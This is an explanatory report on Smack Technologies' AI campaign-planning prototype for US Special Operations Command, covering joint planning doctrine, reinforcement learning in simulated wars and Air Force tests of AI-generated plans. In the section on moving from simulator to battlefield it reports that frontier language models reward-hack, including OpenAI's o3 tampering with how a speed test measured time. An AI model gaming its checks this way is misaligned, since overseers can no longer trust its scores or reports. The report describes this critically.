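# Smack Technologies' agreement with US Special Operations Command for an AI campaign-planning prototype

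## How a joint military campaign is planned

In October 2026, the Texas start-up Smack Technologies announced that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) would prototype Omega, Smack's software for drafting military plans, under an agreement worth up to $7.5 million. The company's founder and chief executive, Andy Markoff, gave the terms to Brandi Vincent for *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* (2026). The article describes Omega as generating courses of action, the possible plans that a staff gives a commander to compare.

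Officers already plan joint campaigns using a written procedure and ordinary office software. How much a program could help depends on which tasks take most of their time and how much of the work is calculation rather than judgement.

### Special Operations Command

SOCOM organises, equips and deploys the special operations forces of all the US services. These small, selected units carry out raids and reconnaissance, hunt terrorist groups and train foreign troops. The command dates from April 1987 and is based in Tampa, Florida. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts its strength at about 70,000 people, some 3,500 of them at headquarters. Its commander told Congress, at a hearing covered by Small Wars Journal, that more than 6,500 special operations personnel were abroad in 80 countries.

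Under the US Code's *Unified combatant command for special operations forces*, SOCOM's main function is to prepare special operations forces for missions. The commander of the region where a mission takes place normally commands it, unless the president or the defence secretary orders otherwise. The statute also lets SOCOM develop and buy equipment specific to special operations under its own acquisition executive, so it can contract for a prototype without waiting for the Army or the Navy to seek one.

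SOCOM has reason to want a tool for planning whole joint campaigns, because special forces seldom work alone. They make up three per cent of the US military and take less than two per cent of the Pentagon's budget, according to *Statement for the Record*, a submission to the Senate by the Pentagon official who oversees special operations and the admiral who commands SOCOM (Anderson and Bradley, 2026). Each region has a theatre special operations command, whose job is to fit them into the regional commander's operations. If rivalry with China turned into war, Anderson and Bradley would expect special forces to provide access and to bring intelligence and targeting together for the joint force. Bradley went further in a May 2026 speech, calling special forces a core element of a main effort that the other services would carry out (The Washington Times, 2026). If he is right, a special operations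 plan needs to account for what the bombers and submarines are doing.

### What "joint" and "campaign" mean

*Joint* means that two or more services act together. This is difficult because each service has its own doctrine (its written, agreed practices) and buys its own command software. Markoff, who spent ten and a half years in the Marine Corps, said in an interview for Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance* that the Air Force and the Navy carry out some procedures differently and that nobody has reconciled them. A joint staff has to pick one way or find a compromise before it can put both services into the same plan.

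A *joint campaign*, in the ordinary sense, is a series of linked operations by several services towards one objective. Staffs plan it over weeks or months. The Normandy landings are a familiar example. *The Art of Campaigning* (Bell, Hollandsworth and colleagues, 2025) traces how the Pentagon broadened the term. In 2008 Defence Secretary Robert Gates told the regional commands to write standing plans for their theatres. The first came out in 2010 and were mainly meant to organise cooperation with friendly militaries over five years. "Campaigning" now covers that day-to-day cooperation as well as combat.

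Smack uses the word "campaign" in a sense closer to the old one. Markoff told Military Times that the aim is to sequence strikes over a month or two to wear down an enemy force. This is different from planning five years of activity in a region, with many exercises and training missions.

### From mission to order

US joint staffs follow a seven-step planning procedure that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set out in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. Reading the current joint publications online requires a military access card, according to a March 2025 chart (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025). Outsiders know the procedure from older copies, such as the December 2020 edition, and from people who teach it or used to, including most of the contributors to *The Art of Campaigning*.

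Suppose an enemy has used missile batteries along the shore to close a strait to merchant ships, and the president wants it reopened.

Planning begins when a higher authority orders it or a commander anticipates the need. The staff then starts mission analysis, working out what the order requires, including tasks it does not state. Opening the strait, for example, probably requires clearing mines as well as stopping missile attacks. The staff lists the available forces and the limits on their use, and writes a short mission statement. It fills gaps in the facts with assumptions, such as that a neighbouring country will let aircraft cross its territory. Bell and colleagues advise planners to make as few assumptions as they can, since each one adds risk. They also warn that assumptions are less rational than planners like to think, because they are distorted by time pressure and by mirror imaging,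 the habit of assuming that the enemy reasons as the planners do. They recommend better intelligence and a "red team" of people from varied backgrounds whose job is to challenge the assumptions.

Next the staff develops courses of action. For the strait, one might be to bomb the batteries for ten days and then sweep the mines. Another might be to jam the shore radars and run convoys through at night, and a third to land troops and take the coast. Joint Publication 5-0 requires each course of action to be adequate for the mission, feasible with the forces and time available, acceptable in its cost and risk, complete, and distinguishable from the others. The last requirement exists because staffs tend to offer a commander one real plan and two weak variations on it.

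The staff then analyses each course of action, mostly by wargaming. Officers talk or play the plan through in turns, with a friendly action, the enemy's reaction and a friendly counteraction. Intelligence officers play the enemy, using estimates of the opponent's most likely and most dangerous actions. The wargame is used mainly to find what the draft plan left out, not to pick a winner. For example, it may show that tanker aircraft would run short on the third day, or that the convoy commander would have to decide whether to turn back an hour before the jamming had any effect.

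The staff compares the courses of action with each other only after that, using criteria agreed with the commander. Many staffs use a table of scores and weights. For example, the bombing plan might score 3 for speed and 1 for avoiding losses, while the night convoys score 1 and 3. If avoiding losses counts double, the convoys win by 7 points to 5. If speed counts double, the bombing plan wins by the same margin. The result depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgment and can't be calculated.

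The commander may choose one of the plans, alter it, combine two or send the staff back to start again. The staff then writes a plan or an order setting out who does what, where and when, with annexes on matters such as intelligence and supply. Assessment continues from then until the end of the operation. Units report what they did, intelligence officers judge what effect it had, and the staff measures the effect against the objective. For example, if the objective is to restore commercial shipping, sinking ten missile boats achieves little if shipowners still refuse to sail.

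The seven steps are set out in order, but in practice staffs return to earlier ones. A wargame can disprove an assumption made during mission analysis and force the staff to begin again. Bell and colleagues also complain that planners often skip what doctrine calls operational design, in which they should first understand the political aim and the surroundings and define the problem. Staffs that go straight to mission analysis risk producing an excellent solution to the wrong problem. They add that the seven steps suit a crisis or a specific contingency better than a long campaign.

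Much of a command's work, by their account, is routine and calculation about observable things. The rest depends on inference and insight, which they compare to artistry. Planners can calculate fuel, flight times and weapon ranges, but must infer whether the enemy's government would treat a landing on its coast as the start of an invasion, which could matter more than fuel.

### Objectives, tactics and tasks

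Markoff described Omega's output to Vincent as objectives, the tactics that achieve them and the tasks that carry out those tactics, "all linked as a single plan". Any sound plan has this structure. In the invented case, the objective is for merchant ships to pass through the strait safely within two weeks. One tactic is to blind the coastal radars and hit the missile launchers when they move. The tasks are more specific: one aircraft jams one radar from 02:00 to 02:40, a tanker waits at a given point to refuel it, and a submarine fires on a launcher site at 02:15.

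Jamming and missile strikes both count as *fires*, the military word for using weapons or other means against a target. A joint plan may use fires from every service, and planners can trace the links between them in both directions. If the tanker is cancelled, the jammer has to leave early, the submarine's missiles then face a working radar, and the strait may reopen later than planned. Tracing the links down from the objectives shows whether a task is worth doing, since a strike that serves no objective wastes a missile.

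Doctrine similarly distinguishes strategic aims, operational plans and tactical actions. Bell and colleagues quote the theorist Milan Vego, who describes the operational commander's job as "bridging and interfacing", which means keeping what politicians want connected to what aircrews do. If the plan is a set of slides, that connection is recorded mainly in the memories of the people who made them. When one task changes, somebody has to remember what else depended on it.

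### The three decision horizons

Markoff divides the planning that military staffs do into three decision horizons, based on how far ahead a plan looks. Smack Technologies used the same division in its March 2026 funding announcement. The deliberate horizon covers the next one to six months. The execution horizon covers the next one to four days, within the longer plan. The dynamic horizon is the present moment, when an aircraft is already in the air and something has gone wrong. Markoff gave Military Times his estimate of how long people take to plan at each horizon.

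| Horizon | What the plan covers | Time to plan by hand, according to Markoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The next one to six months | Sometimes about a month |
| Execution | The next one to four days | One to four days |
| Dynamic | Right now | A few seconds |

These are round numbers, and he gave no staff sizes or sample of operations to support them. He also has a commercial interest in faster planning. The numbers are still believable, because the air tasking order, the US military's daily schedule of flights, has traditionally taken about three days to prepare for one day of flying. That is, if anything, slower than his middle figure.

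In the middle row, a staff needs four days to plan four days of operations, so it has to plan continuously, starting on the next period as soon as the current one begins. The facts it had on the first morning are four days old when the plan takes effect and eight days old when the plan runs out, which is tolerable against an enemy who stays put.

People working on the dynamic horizon are already quick because they have to be, so a program could save them little time. It might help them make better use of the seconds they have by showing how a diversion would affect the rest of the plan before they order it.

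### Mosul, 2016

Markoff's example of planning by hand is the campaign to retake Mosul, the Iraqi city that Islamic State had held since 2014. He was then a Marine Raider, a member of the Marine Corps' special operations force, and a special operations officer in the task force running the campaign. He told Cerebral Valley that he ran the *kill chain* for the Kurdish and Iraqi forces in northern Iraq, which had American teams embedded among them. A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

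The staff used PowerPoint to run targeting and to draw schedules as Gantt charts, the bar charts that project managers use. They matched weapons to targets on whiteboards. By his account, they crashed SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, every morning by trying to upload the charts.

Choosing targets was a bigger problem than the clumsy software. The front ran for about a hundred miles, with thousands of potential targets along it, and Markoff told Military Times that there were never enough munitions. Air strikes were an effective way to clear an area, but he had to keep working out in his head which targets were worth one and what to hold back for targets that had not appeared yet. If a particular kind of threat might appear later, an aircraft with the right weapon had to be overhead when it did, and that weapon was then unavailable for anything else.

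With a single weapon, deciding whether to hold back is simple. Suppose the target in view is worth 3, and a target worth 10 may appear before the aircraft runs low on fuel. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, waiting is worth 4 on average and the officer should wait; if it is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 2 and the officer should strike now. These numbers are made up, and an officer under pressure also has to rely on guesses. With more weapons, the problem becomes too large for mental arithmetic. There are about 1.86 million ways to assign five different weapons to separate targets from a list of twenty, even before considering timing, fuel or which targets matter to the campaign. Markoff describes the problem as pairing assets with targets and scheduling them at the same time, with a longer aim in view.

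His account is one participant's recollection, and it now also serves as the company's founding story. Still, all of it is believable, and Mosul was in important ways an easy case. Islamic State had no air force, and coalition aircraft could circle over the city for hours while someone on the ground decided what to do.

### War against a peer

US planners do not expect to have that advantage against a peer, meaning an opponent with forces of comparable quality. They mostly use the term for China and sometimes for Russia. Anderson and Bradley list deterring China among SOCOM's main purposes and describe state adversaries that exploit new technology to shorten the time available for decisions. Markoff's account to Cerebral Valley is more concrete, but it is a forecast that favours his product.

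Control of the air comes first. In its recent wars the United States won air superiority early and then, as Markoff puts it, did whatever it wanted. It could not count on doing so against an enemy of similar strength. Its forces would have to open a gap in the enemy's defences, go in, carry out their mission and get out, assuming the gap would close behind them. Planners call each of these operations a pulse. A campaign would consist of many pulses, each needing its own plan for suppressing radars, escorting aircraft and getting them home.

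The forces in a pulse would also come from far away. Markoff imagines a theatre of 100 million square miles, about half the surface of the Earth, with sensors, weapons and supplies converging from all over the world and individual munitions landing within ten seconds of their appointed time. Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, a flight of a little under three and a half hours at 800 kilometres an hour. An error of one per cent in average speed, which a change in the wind could easily cause, would shift the arrival by two minutes, or twelve times the margin. The timing has to be this precise because the parts of a pulse protect one another. For example, the enemy can see a missile that arrives after the jamming has stopped.

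Markoff estimates that planning one pulse by hand takes three to four days. A mobile launcher can move several times in that period, so part of the target list may be wrong before the first aircraft takes off. During the flight, the weather may turn, an unexpected target may appear, or an aircraft with a faulty sensor may have to go home. The staff must then find a replacement aircraft that can arrive at the original time, or delay the strike and work out how that affects every other force already on its way. In a pulse, the gap might stay open for less than half an hour, whereas a staff in Mosul could delay a strike that long and lose little.

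All this assumes that headquarters can still communicate with its forces. Markoff is planning for communications that drop out, and he told Vincent that adversaries will flood the battlefield with false and poisoned data. A commander might then be unsure where the enemy is and which of his own units received the latest change. Units that have lost contact have to continue with the last version of the plan they received or adapt it themselves. They can do that sensibly only if the plan included the purpose of their task.

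## Smack's founding and the training of its models, 2024 to spring 2026

Andy Markoff and Clint Alanis, both former Marine Raiders, founded Smack Technologies in 2024. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that the company grew out of a conversation in 2023, when Alanis was retiring after 20 years in the Marine Corps and told him that the military still ran its kill chain as it had a decade earlier. Markoff had left in 2017, frustrated with the same process. Neither man thought it would work against China or Russia.

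Smack's name comes from a radio call for striking a target, according to TBPN Digest's *SMAC Technologies raises $32M to build deep reinforcement learning models for military* (2026). That summary of an interview with Markoff misspells the company's name and contradicts itself on when the company began. It says the founders started in January 2024, yet it calls the company 14 months old in March 2026. Smack's own announcements also give 2024.

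### The founders

Markoff earned a degree in political science at Princeton and went on four combat deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the notes to *Decision Dominance, Team Culture, and Smack Technologies with Andy Markoff*, a podcast from The Startup Defense. He spent about half his service in the infantry and half in special operations. Apart from Mosul, the posting most relevant to Smack was at a Marine aviation school in Yuma, Arizona, which he calls the Marine Corps' Top Gun. There he taught fires integration, which means coordinating aircraft, artillery and other weapons in one attack so that they don't interfere with each other. After the Marines he worked at Palantir, which sells data software to the US military, held a couple of other technology jobs and tried working as a mountain guide.

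Alanis, now chief operating officer, also specialised in fires, and the company sold its first software to people who plan them. The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m as the Pentagon's hurry becomes a battlefield-AI business* (2026) counts Dan Gould, the chief technology officer, as a third co-founder, but Smack's March 2026 funding announcement mentions only the two Marines. Start-ups often call people who join early co-founders, so the accounts may not conflict.

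Much of the scientific expertise came from people the founders hired. Greg Passmore, the chief scientist, often argues with Markoff about physics. Ray Gerber, who works on winning contracts, used to plan fires for two successive admirals who commanded US forces in the Pacific. In March 2026 the company had 18 people, split between El Segundo, California, and Texas, where it ran a physics lab.

Markoff told The Startup Defense that he divides military decision software into four parts: data integration, reasoning, the applications people use, and an underlying operating layer. Smack builds the reasoning and some of the applications. It leaves data integration to companies such as Palantir and expects other firms' tools to produce the briefing slides. A small company has little choice but to rely on others in this way, but Smack's plans can only be as good as the data on positions and stock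 levels it gets from their software.

### The first contracts

Smack first prototyped its software with three services, each working on a different decision horizon. The Marine Corps worked on the deliberate horizon (though only out to three months), the Air Force on the execution horizon, and the Navy on the dynamic horizon. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that by early 2026 the company was joining the three into a single workflow, in which the long plan sets up the next few days, which in turn set up what is happening now.

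The Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps thus each paid for a piece of one product, and joining the pieces is the hard part. If the Navy's piece diverts a missile to a target that has just appeared, the Air Force's piece may have already assigned that missile to a strike tomorrow, and the Marine Corps' plan may depend on that strike to open the way for a landing next month. Unless the three pieces share one record of what each missile is for, the software will repeat the problem that staffs already have with slides.

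In its March 2026 announcement, Smack Technologies named two customers, the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab.

The Joint Fires Network is a Pentagon effort to let the services share targets. For example, a Navy ship might find a missile launcher when the nearest aircraft able to hit it belongs to the Air Force. The network combines targeting data with command software and keeps fires tasks in a common data layer, so that every headquarters uses the same information, according to Blumenstein, in *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*. On 1 October 2025, the Air Force set up an office to lead the effort and turn a prototype into a system that the services can maintain and expand. The network suits Smack because it provides shared data that the company doesn't collect itself.

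The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory evaluates technologies that might fill gaps in what Marines can do, according to a statement quoted by Task & Purpose. In February 2024, it brought a converted oil-industry supply ship to a California beach to test whether such a vessel could land cargo, according to one of the lab's photo captions. A contract with the lab pays for an experiment but does not commit the Marine Corps to buying the result.

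Published accounts differ on when Smack won these two contracts. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company had announced them "in July" and that they were together worth more than seven figures. The story ran in The Star as *Pentagon pressure drives Smack's funding round*. The Next Web also put the contracts in July. But Smack had named both customers on 2 March, so it can't have first won their business in July 2026.

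The announcement most likely came in July 2025, and the year was left out. YesPress' *Smack Technologies*, an unsourced company profile, dates both contracts to 2025. YesPress' *Andy Markoff* says the Marine Corps awarded a contract in March 2025 and received a working prototype by that October. YesPress is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the order of events in Smack's own release. Alternatively, Smack may have won further contracts from the same two customers in July 2026. Either way, the relationships are older than the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in the spring of 2026, so the quarrel can't explain how Smack got its start.

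### Learning from reward

Markoff's argument for his method starts with a lack of data. "There is no training set for World War Three," he told reporters on a call covered in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). Many machine-learning systems learn from examples labeled with the right answer, such as thousands of X-rays that doctors have marked. There is no comparable collection of wars between great powers with the right decisions labeled, and Markoff adds that the manuals leave out much of what good planners know.

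Mathematicians have been scheduling convoys and pairing weapons with targets since the Second World War, using explicit optimisation, which needs no examples to learn from. Smack also uses such methods, as Markoff told Vincent in October. Felicis, an investor in Smack, therefore overstates the case when it concludes that deep reinforcement learning in simulation is the "only viable path" for most military decisions.

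He also told Defense One that Claude and rival general-purpose models can't weigh competing goals or calculate which munition has to be where at what time. That criticism is fair for a language model that answers in prose, but much less so for one that can write a scheduling program, run it and check the output, which the leading models could already do when he said it.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. For example, the officer over Mosul has one weapon left and can hit a target worth 3 or hold out for one worth 10. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here one weapon left and a modest target in view. An *action* is a choice available in that state, in this case to strike or to wait. The *reward* is a number received after the action, such as 3 for hitting the modest target or 0 for hitting nothing. The *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing an action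 in each state, and training changes this rule.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest *expected discounted return*:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E means the average over all the ways events might turn out if the choices follow π. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

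With a 40 per cent chance of the better target, waiting was worth 4 before any discount. If that target would appear one step later and γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6, so the best policy is still to wait. If γ is 0.7, waiting is worth 2.8 and the best policy is to strike. The targets are the same in both cases, and only the weight the developers give to delay has changed.

That setting matters a great deal in a long campaign. If a simulation moves forward an hour at a time and γ is 0.99, a reward 30 days away counts for less than a thousandth of the same reward today, and the policy will hardly plan for it. Developers can push γ closer to 1 or have the policy plan in steps of a day or a week, but this makes it harder to work out which earlier choices led to the final reward.

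Without being given the 40 per cent chance, the learner strikes in some trials and waits in others, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards whichever action has brought more reward on average. A short table could hold everything worth learning about two actions, but twenty targets, each either standing or destroyed, have more than a million possible states, even without counting weather, fuel or position. *Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can give a sensible answer for a new state if it has trained on enough similar ones.

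All this takes a huge number of trials, and a real war offers one. Smack therefore needs a simulated war to practise on.

### Building a war to practise on

Markoff told Cerebral Valley that a simulator covering every possible action in a world war would be impossible to build, so Smack starts by choosing the part that a current contract requires.

Staff then interview employees and outside experts who have done the job, using an internal program that Smack had to write for the purpose. Some answers go into a store of text that a simulated participant draws on when it acts, so that a simulated commander behaves somewhat like the person interviewed. Others become hard limits on what the simulation allows.

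Once it has the interviews and the physics, the team produces a *seed scenario*, one complete run of how a particular fight might go. Markoff compares it to a film. Experts go through it frame by frame, stop where something is wrong, and explain why it would never happen. The team records the objection and generates a better version, and the cycle repeats until the experts accept it.

In the strait from the earlier example, the first version might have a missile launcher fire and stay in place. An expert would object that the crew would drive off within minutes, because the launch gives away its position. The team would add that rule, and in the next version the launcher would be gone when an aircraft arrived ten minutes later.

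Smack generates thousands of variations from one good seed by changing the conditions it considers worth exploring. Varying five conditions, with ten values each, gives 100,000 versions of the same fight. The team then trains the models on these versions with reinforcement learning and moves on to the next seed. In reinforcement learning, the agents act in the scenario themselves and can end up doing things that no expert showed them. Markoff says that the company makes films for its agents to watch, but learning by watching would be a different method, in which a model copies what it sees.

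Investors and profile writers add some detail, most of it unchecked. Gaspar-Asaoka and Gillespie write in *Why We Invested In SMACK* that thousands of AI agents train on physics-based simulations of the battlefield. YesPress puts the number of simulated engagements in the millions and names one of the algorithms as MADDPG, which was published in 2017. MADDPG trains several agents together. During training, a separate network scores each agent's choices using information about what all the agents are doing, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. This would suit units that lose contact with headquarters, though YesPress gives no source for its claim that Smack uses the algorithm.

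The method depends heavily on whom Smack interviews. The company often starts with its own growth staff, who also win and carry out its contracts and are mostly Marine veterans. They know the customer well, but they have a stake in the product, and Marines are likely to share some blind spots. Markoff acknowledges that their knowledge, including his own, goes out of date, and says the company needs a steady supply of people who have recently left the service.

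The experts also know more about how American forces fight than about how a Chinese commander would respond, which they can only estimate, however well informed they are. The 100,000 versions of a fight in the strait may differ in weather, numbers and timing and still share one expert's view of the enemy, so they give the model a lot of practice but very little new evidence about the enemy.

### Detailed physics or human judgement

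Markoff says the hardest technical problem is deciding how much of the war to calculate and how much to take from experts. Smack's physics models are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. They can calculate how far an aircraft flies on its fuel. Calculating what a sensor detects is harder because it depends on haze, waves, terrain and the angle of the target, and the calculation soon becomes too slow.

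A hypothetical example shows why slow simulation matters so much. If one simulated battle takes a second, a single computer can run a million in under 12 days. If more detailed physics makes each battle take an hour, the same million takes 114 years. A thousand computers would cut that to about six weeks, but those battles would cover only one version of one scenario.

Markoff thinks that tactics largely come down to seeing and shooting first while being seen last, so a perfect physical model would in theory reproduce the tactics that pilots already use. That would take far too long, so Smack draws on experts to write many of the tactics in from the start. Its staff argue about which human habits are sound enough to build in and which might be mistaken and are worth letting the machine test.

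If the team leaves out a sound tactic, the model may need weeks of computing to rediscover it, or may never find it. If the team builds in a mistaken tactic as a hard limit, training can't reveal the mistake, because the simulation never lets the model try anything else. A preference that training can override when the results justify it is safer than a hard limit. But the results come from the simulator, and where its physics is coarse, they may be wrong while the experts are right.

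### The comparison with Go

AlphaGo is the obvious precedent for a machine that masters strategy by practising. Google DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. Its developers had first trained it on records of human games and then had it play against itself. In 2017 they built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Without human examples to limit it, the new program beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

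That result is encouraging for Smack because it suggests that a machine might find better tactics than the ones officers teach. But DeepMind could drop the human games because simulated Go is the same as real Go, so a move that works in training also works in a match. The rules fit on a page, and the computer applies them perfectly. Both players see the whole board, they take turns, and one of them wins at the end.

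War has no such rulebook. Each side has incomplete and partly false information, and both act at the same time. Equipment sometimes fails, allies have their own aims, and people can disagree about who won.

Smack has to write the rules of its game and decide what counts as winning, which is a bigger obstacle than hidden information. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a computer war game in which players act in real time and can't see most of the map, and by 2019 it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. However, StarCraft has exact rules and a winner, and AlphaStar trained on the game itself. AlphaGo is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find strong play for a given set of rules, but it isn't evidence that Smack has written the right ones.

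### From the simulator to the battlefield

A policy in training tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes, because exploiting a mistake can earn reward just as a good tactic does. If the simulated enemy takes ten seconds too long to switch its radars back on after jamming, the policy may learn to send aircraft through during those ten seconds.

Air combat illustrates the gap between simulation and reality. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real pilot does. When DARPA later put AI agents in control of a modified F-16, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft successfully flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, but the engineers were working with one type of aircraft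 whose behaviour they understood well, and they could compare the simulator with what had happened after each flight.

Robotics researchers have the same problem and have made real progress on it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review by Elie Aljalbout and colleagues, credits methods such as randomly varying the simulator's settings and mixing real data into the training. Smack's variations resemble the first method. If radars take between 5 and 20 seconds to come back on, a model trained across that range should cope. The method only protects against errors in settings that someone thought to vary.

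Real data is a bigger problem. The services can measure a missile's flight on a test range and check fuel use and loading times in exercises, but they can't observe how Chinese commanders would react in a war. The lack of such data rules out learning from examples and also makes it hard to check whether the simulator is right. Smack's argument for its method addresses only the first of these problems.

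Rewards can be badly chosen even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose a developer gives 10 points for each launcher destroyed and takes off 30 for each aircraft lost. The policy will then sacrifice an aircraft to destroy four launchers. If the penalty is 50 points, it won't. Either way, it gains nothing from getting merchant ships through the strait, unless somebody has found a way to score that too. A staff planning by hand agrees on such weights with its commander before comparing courses of action. In a trained model, engineers in California may have set them months earlier, unless the developers left them for the commander to set.

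Far more general AI systems have the same weakness. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR found leading language models raising their scores without doing the work. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 tampered with how the test measured time. Such tampering is easy to spot in a short piece of code, but in a plan with thousands of linked tasks, a reviewer might see only a high score and an odd-looking schedule.

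Finally, the enemy may not behave like the one in training. The best evidence for this comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. It exploited a type of position that KataGo misjudged, in which a ring of stones is surrounded by other stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training against the attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

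KataGo had exact rules and an enormous amount of practice, so simulator errors did not cause its vulnerability. Omega would be harder for an enemy to probe than KataGo, which attackers could play as often as they liked. But an enemy might capture and study a model small enough to travel with troops.

Retraining can help a model keep up with an enemy who changes tactics, but battlefield data may be part of a deception. Markoff told Vincent that Smack prefers offline learning, in which people validate new data before any model trains on it. This makes the models harder to poison but slower to update. If launchers suddenly start behaving in a way that no expert predicted, the validators must decide whether the reports are fake or the enemy has changed its methods. If they reject whatever looks implausible, the model will keep planning against tactics the enemy has abandoned.

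Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Smack's models cope with any of this. The company's March 2026 announcement and Markoff's interview with Cerebral Valley contain no test results, such as comparisons with human planners, success rates on unfamiliar scenarios, or outcomes from exercises. The most specific figure in circulation is from YesPress, which says, without giving a source, that the Marine Corps prototype cut months of planning to about 15 minutes. That figure measures only speed. In a better test, officers who had no part in building the simulator would write the scenarios, a human staff would plan for the same scenarios, and an opposing team would look for ways to make the model fail.

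## What tests of AI-made military plans have found, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has published a test of Omega, so the public evidence on whether software can write usable military plans comes from other products. Much of it comes from the US Air Force, which has compared companies' tools with human staffs since April 2025. Researchers have also tested language models on planning documents, played them against each other in simulated crises, and run machine-made plans through simulated battles.

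The software was faster than people in every test that timed both. The quality of its plans is harder to judge than its speed, because a plan can satisfy everyone who reads it and still fail when an aircraft carries it out.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its series of experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers from several companies and an Air Force unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside the intended users, mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force wants AI to draft plans, as a staff officer would, while commanders give the orders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*.

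The first experiment tested an early decision in a fight, which is whether an action such as striking, rescuing or resupplying an object on the screen is possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one simulated fight with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reported that their average decision time fell to one-seventh with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the battle managers had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said the software's error rate was about the same as the battle managers'.

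Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the tools second. Having half the crews start with the tools would have controlled for this, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon system for a target. This can be slow. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a single task may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft gathering intelligence, and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile-defence batteries and Navy destroyers, which some of the airmen had little training in using.

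The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team running DASH, told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to write ten. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that this made the software 400 times faster per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the team, said it was 16 times faster, and one airman told DefenseScoop that the job took ten minutes without the tools. The figures probably differ because they cover different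 parts of the job.

The official release said that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. General Claude was more cautious and said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor.

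A plan like that looks right because the weapon is in range, the aircraft is available and the times add up. To see what is wrong, an officer has to know the weapon and check the forecast. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to handle such details.

The time saved depends on how long people take to check the results. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 would be wrong, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 300 would need two and a half hours to find them. Even ten plans, at two minutes each, would take 20 minutes to check, longer than the human staff took to write three. The tools did rank their options, so an officer could check only the first few, but the ranking would have to be good, and the other 290 or so options would be of little use.

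### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

DASH 3, held in September 2025, produced the most impressive result so far and is the test closest to Omega's purpose. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools to generate courses of action. To send in a bomber, for example, the software had to choose a route and arrange refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kind of problem.

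Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of plans made by people. People took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than one. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

These figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools and does not say who the graders were, whether they knew which plans came from a machine, or how many plans they marked. If 97 per cent means 29 plans out of 30, for example, the tool's true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 per cent, though that would still be far better than 48 per cent.

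Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). His team had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. The operators had an hour to solve problems involving several services, under pressure and without the classified systems and data they normally use. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

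The company with the best tool had also cleaned up its data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The test may therefore have been unlikely to reveal the kind of mistake that General Claude had described after DASH 2.

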